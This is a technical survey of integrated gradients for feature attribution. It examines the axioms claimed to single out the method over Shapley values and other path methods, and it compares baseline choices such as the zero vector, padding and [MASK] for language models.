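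Sundararajan and colleagues argued that the axioms make integrated gradients the natural choice for neural networks, although other cost-sharing rules satisfy many of the same axioms. Both steps of their argument have gaps, and closing them requires additional axioms that are easier to dispute.

### Friedman's theorem and the 2017 argument

The demands need not grow together. They could also grow one town at a time, or along any other path. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that every cost-sharing rule that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom is an average of such path methods:

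$$A_k(x, F) = \int A_k^{\gamma}(x, F)\, d\mu_x(\gamma).$$

Here $\mu_x$ is a probability distribution over monotone paths from 0 to $x$, meaning paths on which no coordinate reverses direction. It may depend on the demands $x$ but not on the cost function $F$. The theorem's assumptions are natural for costs: supplying nobody costs nothing, extra demand never lowers the cost, the cost function has continuous derivatives, and no town's share is negative.

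Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem to support the claim that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They then argued that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. For example, suppose $F = x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. If we draw the path in a unit square with $x_1$ on the horizontal axis, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the curve and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The diagonal gives each feature ½, whereas a curve below the diagonal gives $x_1$ less. A curve that crosses the diagonal could still split the square equally, so the proof uses a function that changes only on a stretch where one coordinate is larger than the other.

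### Paths that double back

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't apply to neural networks. The theorem assumes that attributions are never negative, but a network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative. Without that assumption, the axioms don't exclude paths that reverse direction.

Their counterexample uses $F = x_1 x_2$ again, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0,1)$, then to $(1,1)$, and then to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second because $x_1$ rises, and returns to 0 on the third because $x_2$ falls. The scores are therefore $(1, -1)$. This method satisfies all four axioms, but no average of monotone paths could produce a negative score here, because $F$ never decreases when either input grows.

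The scores can be arbitrarily extreme. If the path circles the unit square $n$ times clockwise before following the diagonal to $(1,1)$, the scores for $x_1 x_2$ are $½ + n$ and $½ - n$. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the four axioms is an average over paths, monotone or not. They also found counterexamples to two uniqueness claims from 2020 that relied on the same cost-sharing literature.

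They fix this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the output never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, no feature may get a negative score. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, it characterizes the averages of monotone path methods. The proof reduces the problem to Friedman's. On a bounded region, a function with continuous derivatives can't fall faster than some fixed rate, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem applies to both the sum and the linear function, and linearity lets us subtract the attributions of one from those of the other. The result extends to networks with ReLU units as long as the paths don't run along the kinks.

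### Curved paths that preserve symmetry

The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The axiom applies only when two features have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, so a method can follow the diagonal in those cases and do something else in all others. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, construct such a method. For a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input $(q_1, q_2)$ with positive coordinates, their path is

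$$\gamma_i(t) = t\,q_i - t(1-t)(q_1 - q_2)^2, \qquad i = 1, 2.$$

When $q_1 = q_2$, the last term vanishes and the path is straight, as symmetry requires; otherwise it bends. At the input $(1, ½)$, the function $x_1 x_2$ outputs ½, which the bent path splits into attributions of about 0.23 and 0.27, whereas IG gives ¼ to each variable.

Lerma and Lucas intended their paths to be monotone, but the paths are monotone only when the two inputs are close enough together. At $(1, 3)$, the first coordinate falls to about −0.56 before it rises to 1. An alternative from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn never turns back:

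$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

At $(1, ½)$, this path gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1 for the same product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom that covers unequal inputs, and found another path that satisfies it but is not straight.

Lerma and Lucas prove that, for strictly monotone paths, symmetry requires two coordinates with equal starting points and equal endpoints to stay equal along the whole path. Embedding coordinates almost never have exactly the same value, except when a word occurs twice, so the axiom hardly restricts the path for most texts. Lerma and Lucas still favor straight lines because they are simple, and call their own counterexample artificial.

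Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance. The axiom requires that the scores stay the same when we change the units of a feature and adjust the model accordingly, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Formally, if $T$ replaces $x_i$ by $cx_i + d$ with $c \neq 0$, then

$$A(x, x', F) = A\big(T(x),\, T(x'),\, F \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

The path with the exponents fails this test because doubling the units of a feature multiplies its exponent by four. For any method that passes, we can rescale every feature so that its baseline is 0 and its input is 1. All the coordinates then have the same endpoints, so by symmetry they stay equal along the whole path. The path is therefore the diagonal, and undoing the rescaling gives the straight line used by integrated gradients.

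### Axioms that exclude averages

This proof assumes a single path, whereas the Shapley value averages over $n!$ paths, one for each order in which the $n$ features can switch from baseline to input. The Shapley value satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded in 2017 that averages of this kind satisfy their axioms too. Their main objection was the amount of computation the Shapley value requires, which has no bearing on whether its scores are right. A single order takes $n$ evaluations of the network, about as many as a whole IG computation when $n$ is in the hundreds.

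To exclude the Shapley value on principle, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider three further requirements. Proportionality applies to functions that depend only on the total $\sum_i x_i$. With a baseline of zero, each feature's score must then be proportional to its value. Take a version of the saturating network with two inputs,

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2),$$

at the input $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 and stays there once the total reaches 1. On the straight path $(t, 3t)$ this happens at $t = ¼$, so IG gives ¼ and ¾, in proportion to the inputs. In the Shapley calculation, whichever feature comes first lifts the output all the way to 1, so each gets ½.

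Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of change, $A_i / (x_i - x'_i)$. If the slope of $F$ in feature $i$ is nowhere greater than the slope of another function $G$ in feature $j$, then the score per unit of $i$ in $F$ must not exceed the score per unit of $j$ in $G$. A feature that equals its baseline must score zero. In the saturating example, the slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, so their scores per unit must be equal. IG gives ¼ per unit to both, but the Shapley value gives ½ per unit to $x_1$ and only ⅙ to $x_2$.

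The remaining requirement fixes the scores for monomials, which are products of powers. Let $F(x) = \prod_k (x_k - x'_k)^{m_k}$ and let $M$ be the sum of the powers. On the straight path, $\partial F / \partial x_i$ times the displacement $x_i - x'_i$ equals $m_i t^{M-1} F(x)$, and integrating over $t$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \frac{m_i}{M}\, F(x).$$

Each feature's share is its power divided by the sum of the powers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn illustrate this with $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$, evaluated where both features are 2 above their baselines. The output is $2^{101}$, and IG gives $\tfrac{100}{101}$ of it to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{101}$ to $x_2$. The Shapley value gives half to each, because the output is zero whenever either feature is at its baseline. They call the equal split naive, since the computation multiplies by $x_1 - x'_1$ a hundred times and by $x_2 - x'_2$ once.

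With these requirements, they prove four characterizations of integrated gradients:

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Methods with a single monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
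| All baseline methods | The rule for monomials, continuity of Taylor approximations |

Continuity of Taylor approximations means that as polynomial approximations of a function improve, their scores approach those of the function itself. The last two rows hold for analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Adding non-decreasing positivity extends the symmetric monotonicity result to ReLU networks, wherever IG is defined. The 2025 journal version retains these results, which appear to be the firmest answer to whether the axioms single out IG. Still, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any single attribution method is best, and suggest that the added axioms show in which contexts IG is preferable.

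### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

The Shapley value also has a uniqueness theorem, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) restates: it is the only value that satisfies dummy, anonymity, efficiency and linearity. Anonymity means that relabeling the features doesn't change their scores, and efficiency is another name for completeness. The proof starts with a function that equals 1 if every feature in some set $S$ is present and 0 otherwise. Dummy gives features outside $S$ a score of 0, anonymity gives those inside equal scores, and efficiency makes the scores add up to 1, so each feature in $S$ gets $1/|S|$. Every function of which features are present is a weighted sum of such functions, up to a constant, so linearity determines its scores too.

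The two theorems are compatible because the Shapley theorem concerns features that are either present or absent, with no values in between for which slopes or powers would matter. By the rule for monomials, IG divides a product such as $x_1 x_2 x_3$ equally among its features when the baseline is zero, just as the Shapley value does. The two methods therefore agree on all multilinear functions, in which no feature is raised to a power, and on sums of functions of one variable. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) had already proved that only one method satisfies a similar list of axioms for multilinear functions.

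This gives an exact account of how the methods differ on text. Let $h(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ be the model's output when word $i$ is mixed into its baseline in the proportion $a_i$. The Shapley value uses $h$ only where every $a_i$ is 0 or 1. Let $m$ be the multilinear function that agrees with $h$ at all those points. Then the Shapley scores for $h$ equal the IG scores for $m$, and by linearity

$$\mathrm{IG}(h) - \mathrm{Shapley}(h) = \mathrm{IG}(h - m).$$

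The function $h - m$ is zero for every combination of whole words and baselines, so the disagreement comes entirely from partly faded words. The two "not good" models, $b - 2ab$ and $b - 2a^2b$, agree on every text, so they have the same Shapley scores, $(-1, 0)$. IG gives these scores only for the first model, which is multilinear.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley value on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. On the straight path $(t, 3t)$, the first feature is always the smaller one, so only its gradient is non-zero and IG gives $(1, 0)$. In the Shapley calculation, changing the first feature in the order from its baseline to its input value has no effect, and changing the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Averaging over both orders gives $(½, ½)$. IG credits only the smaller feature, which limits the output, while the Shapley value credits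 both because the output rises only if both features change. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

The Shapley value behaves better than IG when the input in this example changes slightly. At the input $(0.9, 1)$, IG gives the first feature a score of 0.9. If that feature rises to 1.1, the second feature limits the output instead, and the first feature's IG score drops to 0, even though raising it never lowers the output. Its Shapley score rises from 0.45 to 0.5. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that IG scores can change abruptly in networks with ReLU or max units. The scores change gradually if the network's gradient does.

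Economists call the property that IG lacks here demand monotonicity. For example, a town that asks for more water should not pay less. Friedman and Moulin (1999), in *Three methods to share joint costs or surplus*, studied linear methods that satisfy dummy. They showed that, among these methods, scale invariance and demand monotonicity lead to the random-order values, which average over orders of the features and include the Shapley value. Scale invariance and proportionality lead to Aumann–Shapley. The saturating example shows why these methods can't satisfy all three properties. In any order the first feature takes the whole score of 1, so a random-order value can give scores proportional to the input $(1,3)$ only by favoring $x_2$, which would give the wrong scores at $(3,1)$. Since no method can have every property on the list, a user who prefers IG has to value proportional scores more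 than demand monotonicity.

### The case for and against in embedding space

The argument for a straight line is strong within a single word's embedding, because the axes of an embedding space are largely arbitrary. If all the embeddings were rotated and the next step of the computation undid the rotation, the model would give the same output for every text, so a word's score shouldn't change either. The signed sum of IG scores over the word's dimensions doesn't change, because rotation keeps the line straight and preserves the dot product of gradient and displacement.

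Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post about activations inside networks, turns this idea into an axiom. If one axis points from the baseline to the actual vector, that coordinate should get the whole score, since the others are zero at both ends. On a path that is monotone in these axes, the other coordinates can't change, so the path must be straight. The post relies on the uncorrected form of Friedman's theorem, so its proof needs non-decreasing positivity as an extra premise. The proof also needs more than symmetry under rotation, because *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a path that isn't straight but still rotates with the input whenever the rotation leaves the model unchanged.

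The argument doesn't extend from one word to several, because words are separate features and their scores need not stay the same under a rotation that mixes "not" with "good". A path could bring in "not" along a straight line in its own embedding space and then do the same for "good". With the model $b - 2ab$, that order gives "not" and "good" scores of $(0, -1)$, and the reverse order gives $(-2, 1)$. IG brings both words in together, which favors neither. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which also favors neither, and here both methods give $(-1, 0)$. The choice between IG and a Shapley value that treats each word as one feature therefore depends on proportionality, symmetric monotonicity or the rule for monomials.

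Proportionality makes little sense for individual embedding coordinates. In cost sharing it applies when everyone contributes the same thing, such as dollars, but 0.3 in one coordinate has no fixed relation to 0.3 in another. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit the axiom looks more sensible for costs than for machine learning. Proportionality is more attractive for a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A word with three times the evidence would then get three times the score. Anyone who accepts proportionality for these simple classifiers, along with the other four axioms, has to accept IG for language models too, because linearity and the other axioms must hold for all functions. But the Shapley answer is also defensible when either word alone would have been enough.

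The rule for monomials is the hardest to defend. As with $a$ and $a^2$ in the "not good" models, we cannot tell from any text whether a model raised a word's presence to the first power or the hundredth, but IG would give the word half the credit in the first case and almost all of it in the second. Someone who wants to know what happens when words are missing therefore has a reason to prefer the Shapley value, if they have enough compute to calculate it.

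### Newer work gives up some of the axioms

Several recent methods follow curved paths, and most of their proofs concern the original axioms rather than the added ones. *IG2* (2024) builds its path from the model's gradients and argues that the method satisfies completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry. Linearity is not on the list, as expected, because the paths in Friedman's theorem cannot depend on the function, and a path that changes with the model generally breaks linearity. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) routes the path through a graph of causal relations between features. It retains linearity, completeness and symmetry but gives up one of the original axioms, and some of its proofs need extra conditions on the graph. A user can work out from the characterizations of IG which axiom such a method must have given up, but the characterizations don't refute the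 method.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the axioms too restrictive. They show that completeness, dummy and linearity force every method into the form

$$A(x, x', f) = \nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + A(x, x', R),$$

where $x_0$ is any chosen point, $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates, and $R$ is what remains of $f$ after subtracting its linear approximation at $x_0$. With $x_0 = x$ and a zero baseline, the first term is gradient times input. If the model is nearly linear, all such methods give nearly the same scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau bound the remainder, but they assume that functions with nearly equal values get nearly equal scores, which is true of the Shapley value and false of IG. The function $\sin(n(x_1 - x_2))/\sqrt{n}$ never exceeds $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, yet its IG scores at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline are $\sqrt{n}$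 and $-\sqrt{n}$. For language models, which are far from linear, the result leaves plenty of room for methods to disagree.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau find linearity the only axiom that is reasonable for any method, but Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reject it in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. A function that depends on which of ten words are present has 1,023 free values, not counting its value for the empty text. A linear method reduces these to ten scores, so it must give the same scores to very different functions. Li and colleagues design nonlinear alternatives to the Shapley value that keep its other axioms. On a test that adds features in order of their scores, these alternatives showed promise compared with variants of the Shapley value that drop only completeness.

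## Which vector should stand for an absent word?

The axioms hold for any fixed baseline, and almost any baseline passes the completeness check with enough steps, so neither helps to choose one. A user of integrated gradients has to decide which vector should represent a missing word, and every score depends on that decision. The Alan Turing Institute's *Feature Attribution with Integrated Gradients in NLP*, a short guide to the method, warns that the choice "substantially affects" the results and that the best baseline varies by application.

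### How the baseline enters the scores

Each IG score is the displacement $x_{ij} - x'_{ij}$ times the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The baseline therefore affects both the displacement and the points at which the gradient is evaluated. By completeness, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the baseline also affects their total.

IG multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and its baseline, so anything equal to its baseline scores zero, however much the model relies on it. *LIG* (2026), which applies IG within the layers of a language model to measure what each token contributes to a receiving token, has this problem with one of its baselines. That baseline replaces every contributing vector with the receiving token's own, so the receiving token's contribution to itself is zero by definition. *LIG* therefore computes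 that score with a zero baseline and rescales it.

In a model that adds up evidence from each word, $f = \sum_i w \cdot x_i$, a word's score depends only on its displacement from the baseline. If the same baseline vector $b$ replaces every word, word $i$ scores $w \cdot x_i - w \cdot b$, so changing $b$ shifts all the scores by the same amount. This preserves their signed order but can change which word has the largest absolute score. For example, two words that score 3 and −2 with a zero baseline score 2 and −3 when $w \cdot b = 1$.

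When words interact, the baseline can change the signed order too. Take the sentiment model for "not good", $f(a,b) = b - 2ab$, and let the baseline be $(p, q)$. On the straight line to $(1,1)$, $a$ averages $(1+p)/2$ and $b$ averages $(1+q)/2$. Multiplying the average gradients by the displacements $1-p$ and $1-q$ gives

$$\mathrm{IG} = \big(-(1-p)(1+q),\ -p(1-q)\big).$$

| Baseline | What it contains | Output there | Total to share out | "not" | "good" |
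|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no words | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | "not" | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | "good" | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | both words at half strength | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

If the baseline is "not", adding "good" lowers the sentiment, and "good" gets the whole drop. If the baseline is "good", adding "not" lowers the sentiment from 1 to −1, and "not" gets −2. Each result is correct for its comparison. Someone who wants to know what the negation did would choose "good" as the baseline, while the empty text would suit measuring the effect of the whole phrase.

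The half-strength baseline shows the effect of the path alone. As with the empty text, the two displacements are equal and the total is −1. But the path now covers only the stretch where adding "good" lowers the sentiment, so "good" gets a negative score instead of 0.

### Near-zero output and absence of information

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the model's output is near zero. The attributions then add up to almost the output itself, so a reader can treat them as shares of the prediction without thinking about the baseline. They add that this criterion is not enough, because someone could change a photograph of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that baseline could reflect the doctored image as well as the input. The baseline should therefore also lack any signal, as a black image does.

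Baselines can all meet the near-zero criterion and still give different scores, as the "not good" model shows. Its output is exactly 0 at every baseline $(p, 0)$, where "good" is absent and "not" has strength $p$. The scores for "not" and "good" are then $(-(1-p),\ -p)$, so changing $p$ can split the total of −1 between the two words in any proportion.

The two criteria can also contradict each other. With no information, an image classifier with a thousand classes might give each class a probability of about 0.001, which is near zero, but a sentiment classifier with two equally common classes should give each 0.5. If the sentiment classifier rates a review as positive with probability 0.95, an uninformative baseline leaves only 0.45 to share out among the words. Sharing out nearly all of the 0.95 would require a baseline that resembles a harsh review, and the scores would then mix the praise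 in the text with the criticism in the baseline.

Explaining the difference between the two logits removes this conflict, because a difference of 0 means that the classifier is undecided. The near-zero criterion makes no sense for log-probabilities, since a log-probability of 0 means that the output is already certain at the baseline. *DeltaTrace* (2026) explains the log-probability of a fixed answer from a reasoning model. It does not need the criterion, because it divides up the difference between the log-probabilities with and without the selected prompt tokens, whatever those two values are.

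It is harder to check that a baseline conveys no information than that it produces near-zero output, because the first depends on whether the model has learned how to handle missing words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, doubt that models learn this in ordinary training. They imagine a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. An explanation that replaces the word with [MASK], the token that marks a blank, depends on the model's output for [MASK]. No training example contained that token, so the output depends largely on the model's design and random starting values. The same objection applies to any other baseline that was absent from the classifier's training data.

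They propose training the classifier on such inputs. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the models were much more robust to missing words. This training gives the baseline's output some basis in the data, but it changes the model. If a model is already in use, a user can only choose how to remove the words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways: deleting them, replacing them with a zero vector or a special token, hiding them from the attention layers, and averaging over possible replacements. Some produced more unfamiliar inputs than others, but the extra training helped much more than the choice of method.

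### The zero vector

The zero vector is the original choice for text. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a word with no importance would have the zero vector. They concede that this vector does not correspond to a valid input.

Some evidence, mostly from older models, supports the claim about norms. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) cites studies in which proper nouns had larger norms than function words such as "the", and informative tokens had larger norms than less informative ones. Much of this work concerns static embeddings such as word2vec, which programs used directly, without a language model on top. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found a related pattern in BERT, where frequent words lie near the origin and rare words lie far from it.

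However, a word's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. "Not" is one of the most common words in English, so this pattern would place it near the origin, yet it can reverse the meaning of a review. The pattern also may not hold in every newer model. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) studied a related link, between a token's frequency and the stability of its embedding during training, and found it weak in two EuroBERT models, with correlations of about −0.2 and 0.1.

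*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) gives a reason to doubt that vector norms mean much in such models. BERT's normalization layers fix the norm of each vector, which makes it difficult for the norm to express importance. BERT does discount frequent words, but it does so by changing how much information from each position it mixes into the others. An input embedding's small norm may therefore be a side effect of word frequency that the rest of the network largely ignores.

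The zero vector has also done poorly in experiments. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no clear pattern in IG scores on a question-answering example and suggested that the zero baseline might be the cause, but did not try another. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports poor results with a zero baseline in generative models.

### Padding and [MASK]

Padding tokens lengthen short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses them as its uninformative input because they appear in training regardless of a text's content or label, so the model learns to treat them as meaningless. But a model usually ignores padding because a separate input, the attention mask, marks which positions to skip. Studies that compute IG often keep the original text's mask, as *XU-RS* does,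 so the model processes the padding vector as if it were a word, which it may never have been trained to do.

Researchers also disagree about whether training changes the padding vector. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues that it is untrained and could therefore be close to some words and far from others. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suspect that pretraining or fine-tuning changes it. Enguehard also describes it as a row of zeros, which isn't true of every model. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* cites a proof that, under some assumptions, the best embedding for a token that never occurs in the training text can be extremely far from the origin.

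Enguehard prefers [MASK]. BERT and similar models are trained to predict words that have been randomly replaced with [MASK], so the embedding of [MASK] should be "ideally as close to one word as to any other". Their training also includes many sentences with missing words, which is roughly what a baseline should represent.

The objection is that [MASK] means "guess the word here" rather than "no word here". In "the film was not [MASK]", BERT will fill the gap with something like the adjectives it expects, so the masked position still carries information from the context. Masking every word prevents this, but an input made entirely of [MASK] tokens is out-of-distribution, because BERT's pretraining hides only about 15% of the tokens in a text and fine-tuning a classifier normally involves no masks.

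These objections are weaker for diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over many rounds and so learn to work with heavily masked sequences. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the whole prompt, so the scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt. GPT-2-style generative models have no [MASK] token, so Enguehard uses padding instead, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or the zero vector.

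### The unknown-word token, the average and ordinary tokens

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which evaluates attribution methods for text classifiers, lists two further candidates, the unknown-word token and the average embedding.

The unknown-word token stands for any word outside the model's vocabulary. In older models with whole-word vocabularies, it occurs in ordinary training text, so the model learns to process it in context, which is an advantage over padding. But it also indicates a rare word, such as a surname or a misspelling, and a classifier may treat the presence of a rare word as evidence. Most current tokenizers split unfamiliar words into pieces instead, so the token rarely occurs and its embedding gets little training.

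The average embedding is the mean of all the vectors in the vocabulary. It minimizes the mean squared distance to them, so its position favors no particular word, but there may be no real word near it. An unweighted mean also gives the rarest token as much weight as "the". Most of the vocabulary is rare, and BERT's rare words lie far from the origin and from one another, so the average mainly reflects words that almost never appear in a text.

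Some studies of generative models use an ordinary token. *DeltaTrace* replaces prompt tokens with the end-of-sequence marker, and *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space. Both appear in the model's training data, so their embeddings are not arbitrary, but they do have meanings. A prompt full of end-of-sequence markers is not neutral, because each one signals that the text is over.

### Special tokens and positions

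A text reaches the model with extra tokens around it, such as BERT's [CLS] and [SEP] markers or the template that separates the user's turn from the model's in a chat. If the baseline replaces these tokens too, they receive part of the total attribution. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used a zero baseline at every position for the model OLMoE on 120 factual questions. The template tokens received 36% of the absolute attribution, much of it on the marker that opens the text, while the questions themselves received 25%.

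Many studies avoid this by leaving the markers as they are. In their translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. For models that read images and text, *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) keeps the template, the special tokens and the attention mask, and replaces only the user's words with padding, or with the end-of-sequence marker if the tokenizer has no padding token. The mixtures along the path then look a little more like normal inputs. The unchanged markers get a score of exactly zero because their displacement is zero, so the score doesn't mean that the model ignores them.

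BERT adds a position embedding to each word embedding, so a baseline that sets the sum to zero removes the word's position as well as the word. *Beyond Attention* (2026) addresses the same problem in a model of microbial communities, where each token is the sum of a species embedding and an abundance embedding. An all-zero baseline would erase both the species and its abundance in the sample, so *Beyond Attention* keeps the species embedding and replaces the abundance embedding with the one the model learned for zero abundance.

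Let $v = w + p$ be the sum of a word embedding and a position embedding, and let the baseline be $v' = w_0 + p$. The position embedding cancels in the displacement, $v - v' = w - w_0$, and the gradient with respect to $v$ equals the gradient with respect to $w$. IG therefore gives the same scores for the word embeddings as for the sums, as long as the baseline keeps the position embedding.

If the baseline drops the position, the scores can fail completely. After adding up the embeddings, BERT normalizes each vector by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Multiplying a vector by a positive number $\alpha$ has no effect on the result, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

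$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha v) = \mathrm{LN}(v).$$

On the path from a zero vector to the full sum $v$, the model's output therefore changes abruptly next to the baseline and stays the same the rest of the way. Where the output is constant, the gradient is perpendicular to $v$, so every token gets a score of almost zero and the completeness gap is nearly the whole total. Keeping the position embedding fixed and fading in only the word embedding avoids this. Many current language models encode position inside the attention layers instead, so replacing the embeddings leaves the position information intact.

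### Replacing padding with [MASK]

Enguehard compared padding and [MASK] on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, using classifiers for the three collections of film reviews that Sanyal and Ren used. All IG runs used 50 steps. The table gives the results for removing or keeping the top 20% of words. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Reviews | Model | Comprehensiveness, padding | Comprehensiveness, [MASK] | Sufficiency, padding | Sufficiency, [MASK] |
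|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.273 | 0.151 |
| Stanford | RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.315 | 0.226 |
| Stanford | BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.398 | 0.352 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.114 | 0.033 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.224 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.190 | 0.163 |
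| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.312 | 0.242 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.414 | 0.410 |

[MASK] did better in all nine pairings on both measures, and average comprehensiveness rose from 0.19 to 0.39. Gradient times input uses no baseline, so its results should be identical in both sets of runs. Its comprehensiveness differs by less than 0.01, which suggests there is little noise in that measure, but its log-odds differ much more, for example −0.454 against −0.263 for BERT on the Stanford data. The log-odds test itself must have changed between the two sets, perhaps because it replaced words with whichever token served as the baseline, so log-odds can't be used for this comparison.

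The choice of baseline can also change which attribution method looks better, even when the baseline has nothing to do with how the methods differ. Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG, which follows a path close to real words, had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary IG in all nine pairings with a padding baseline, but lower in all nine with [MASK].

Sinha Roy and Kundu's results have this problem because their method combines a new path with a [MASK] baseline, while the IG scores they compare it with are close to Enguehard's scores for padding. For DistilBERT on the Stanford data, they report comprehensiveness of 0.389 for their method and 0.248 for IG. But ordinary IG with [MASK] reached 0.445 in Enguehard's experiment, and it also scored higher than their method in the other five model and dataset pairs that both papers tested. The [MASK] baseline may therefore account for the entire improvement.

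They chose [MASK] because it met the near-zero criterion better. For a row of 25 identical tokens, the model's output was 0.05 with [MASK] and 0.80 with padding. For 100 tokens, the outputs were 0.07 and 1.12. But for a single token they were 1.36 and 1.40, so [MASK] was far from a neutral baseline for very short texts. A user who measures the output at only one length could miss this.

### A model that favors the zero vector

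Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They studied BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). They tested zero, [MASK], padding and average baselines on 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from stories about verbal abuse and 300 very short tweets. Every baseline kept the original input's [CLS], [SEP] and padding tokens, and they ran IG with 300 steps.

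The choice of baseline made little difference to comprehensiveness or sufficiency. [MASK] was slightly but consistently worse than the other three baselines, which performed about equally well, and the difference was statistically significant. The zero vector gave outputs closest to zero at most text lengths, though padding and the average did better between 10 and 20 tokens. [MASK] had the smallest completeness gap, but the zero vector's was only slightly larger. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector because it was among the best on every measure.

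The two studies contradict each other only on padding and [MASK], since Enguehard did not test the zero vector. The number of steps probably doesn't explain the contradiction. Raising it from 50 to 250 with [MASK] improved BERT's comprehensiveness on the Stanford data only from 0.345 to 0.352, and Aghababaei and colleagues also saw almost no change above 50. Their use of absolute scores to rank the words probably doesn't explain it either. In the additive model, a new baseline changes the order of the absolute scores but not the order of the signed scores, so ranking by absolute scores should have made the baseline matter more.

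Text length may explain part of the difference. In Enguehard's experiment, [MASK] helped most on IMDB, where it raised comprehensiveness by a factor of 2.6 to 2.9, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 on the Stanford and Rotten Tomatoes collections. IMDB reviews are long, and Sinha Roy and Kundu found that padding was furthest from neutral, relative to [MASK], at 100 tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues split the IMDB reviews into sentences and used only those with at most 49 tokens. But the Stanford and Rotten Tomatoes texts are also single sentences or short passages, and padding still did clearly worse on them.

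The model is the more likely explanation. Hase and colleagues' argument implies that fine-tuned models will respond differently to a row of [MASK] or padding tokens, because their training data doesn't determine the response. BERTAgent also predicts a number on a scale with a neutral point, whereas Enguehard's models choose between two classes. If this explanation is right, no baseline is best for all text models. [MASK] would then be a reasonable first choice for classifiers like Enguehard's, but users of other models would have to repeat the comparison.

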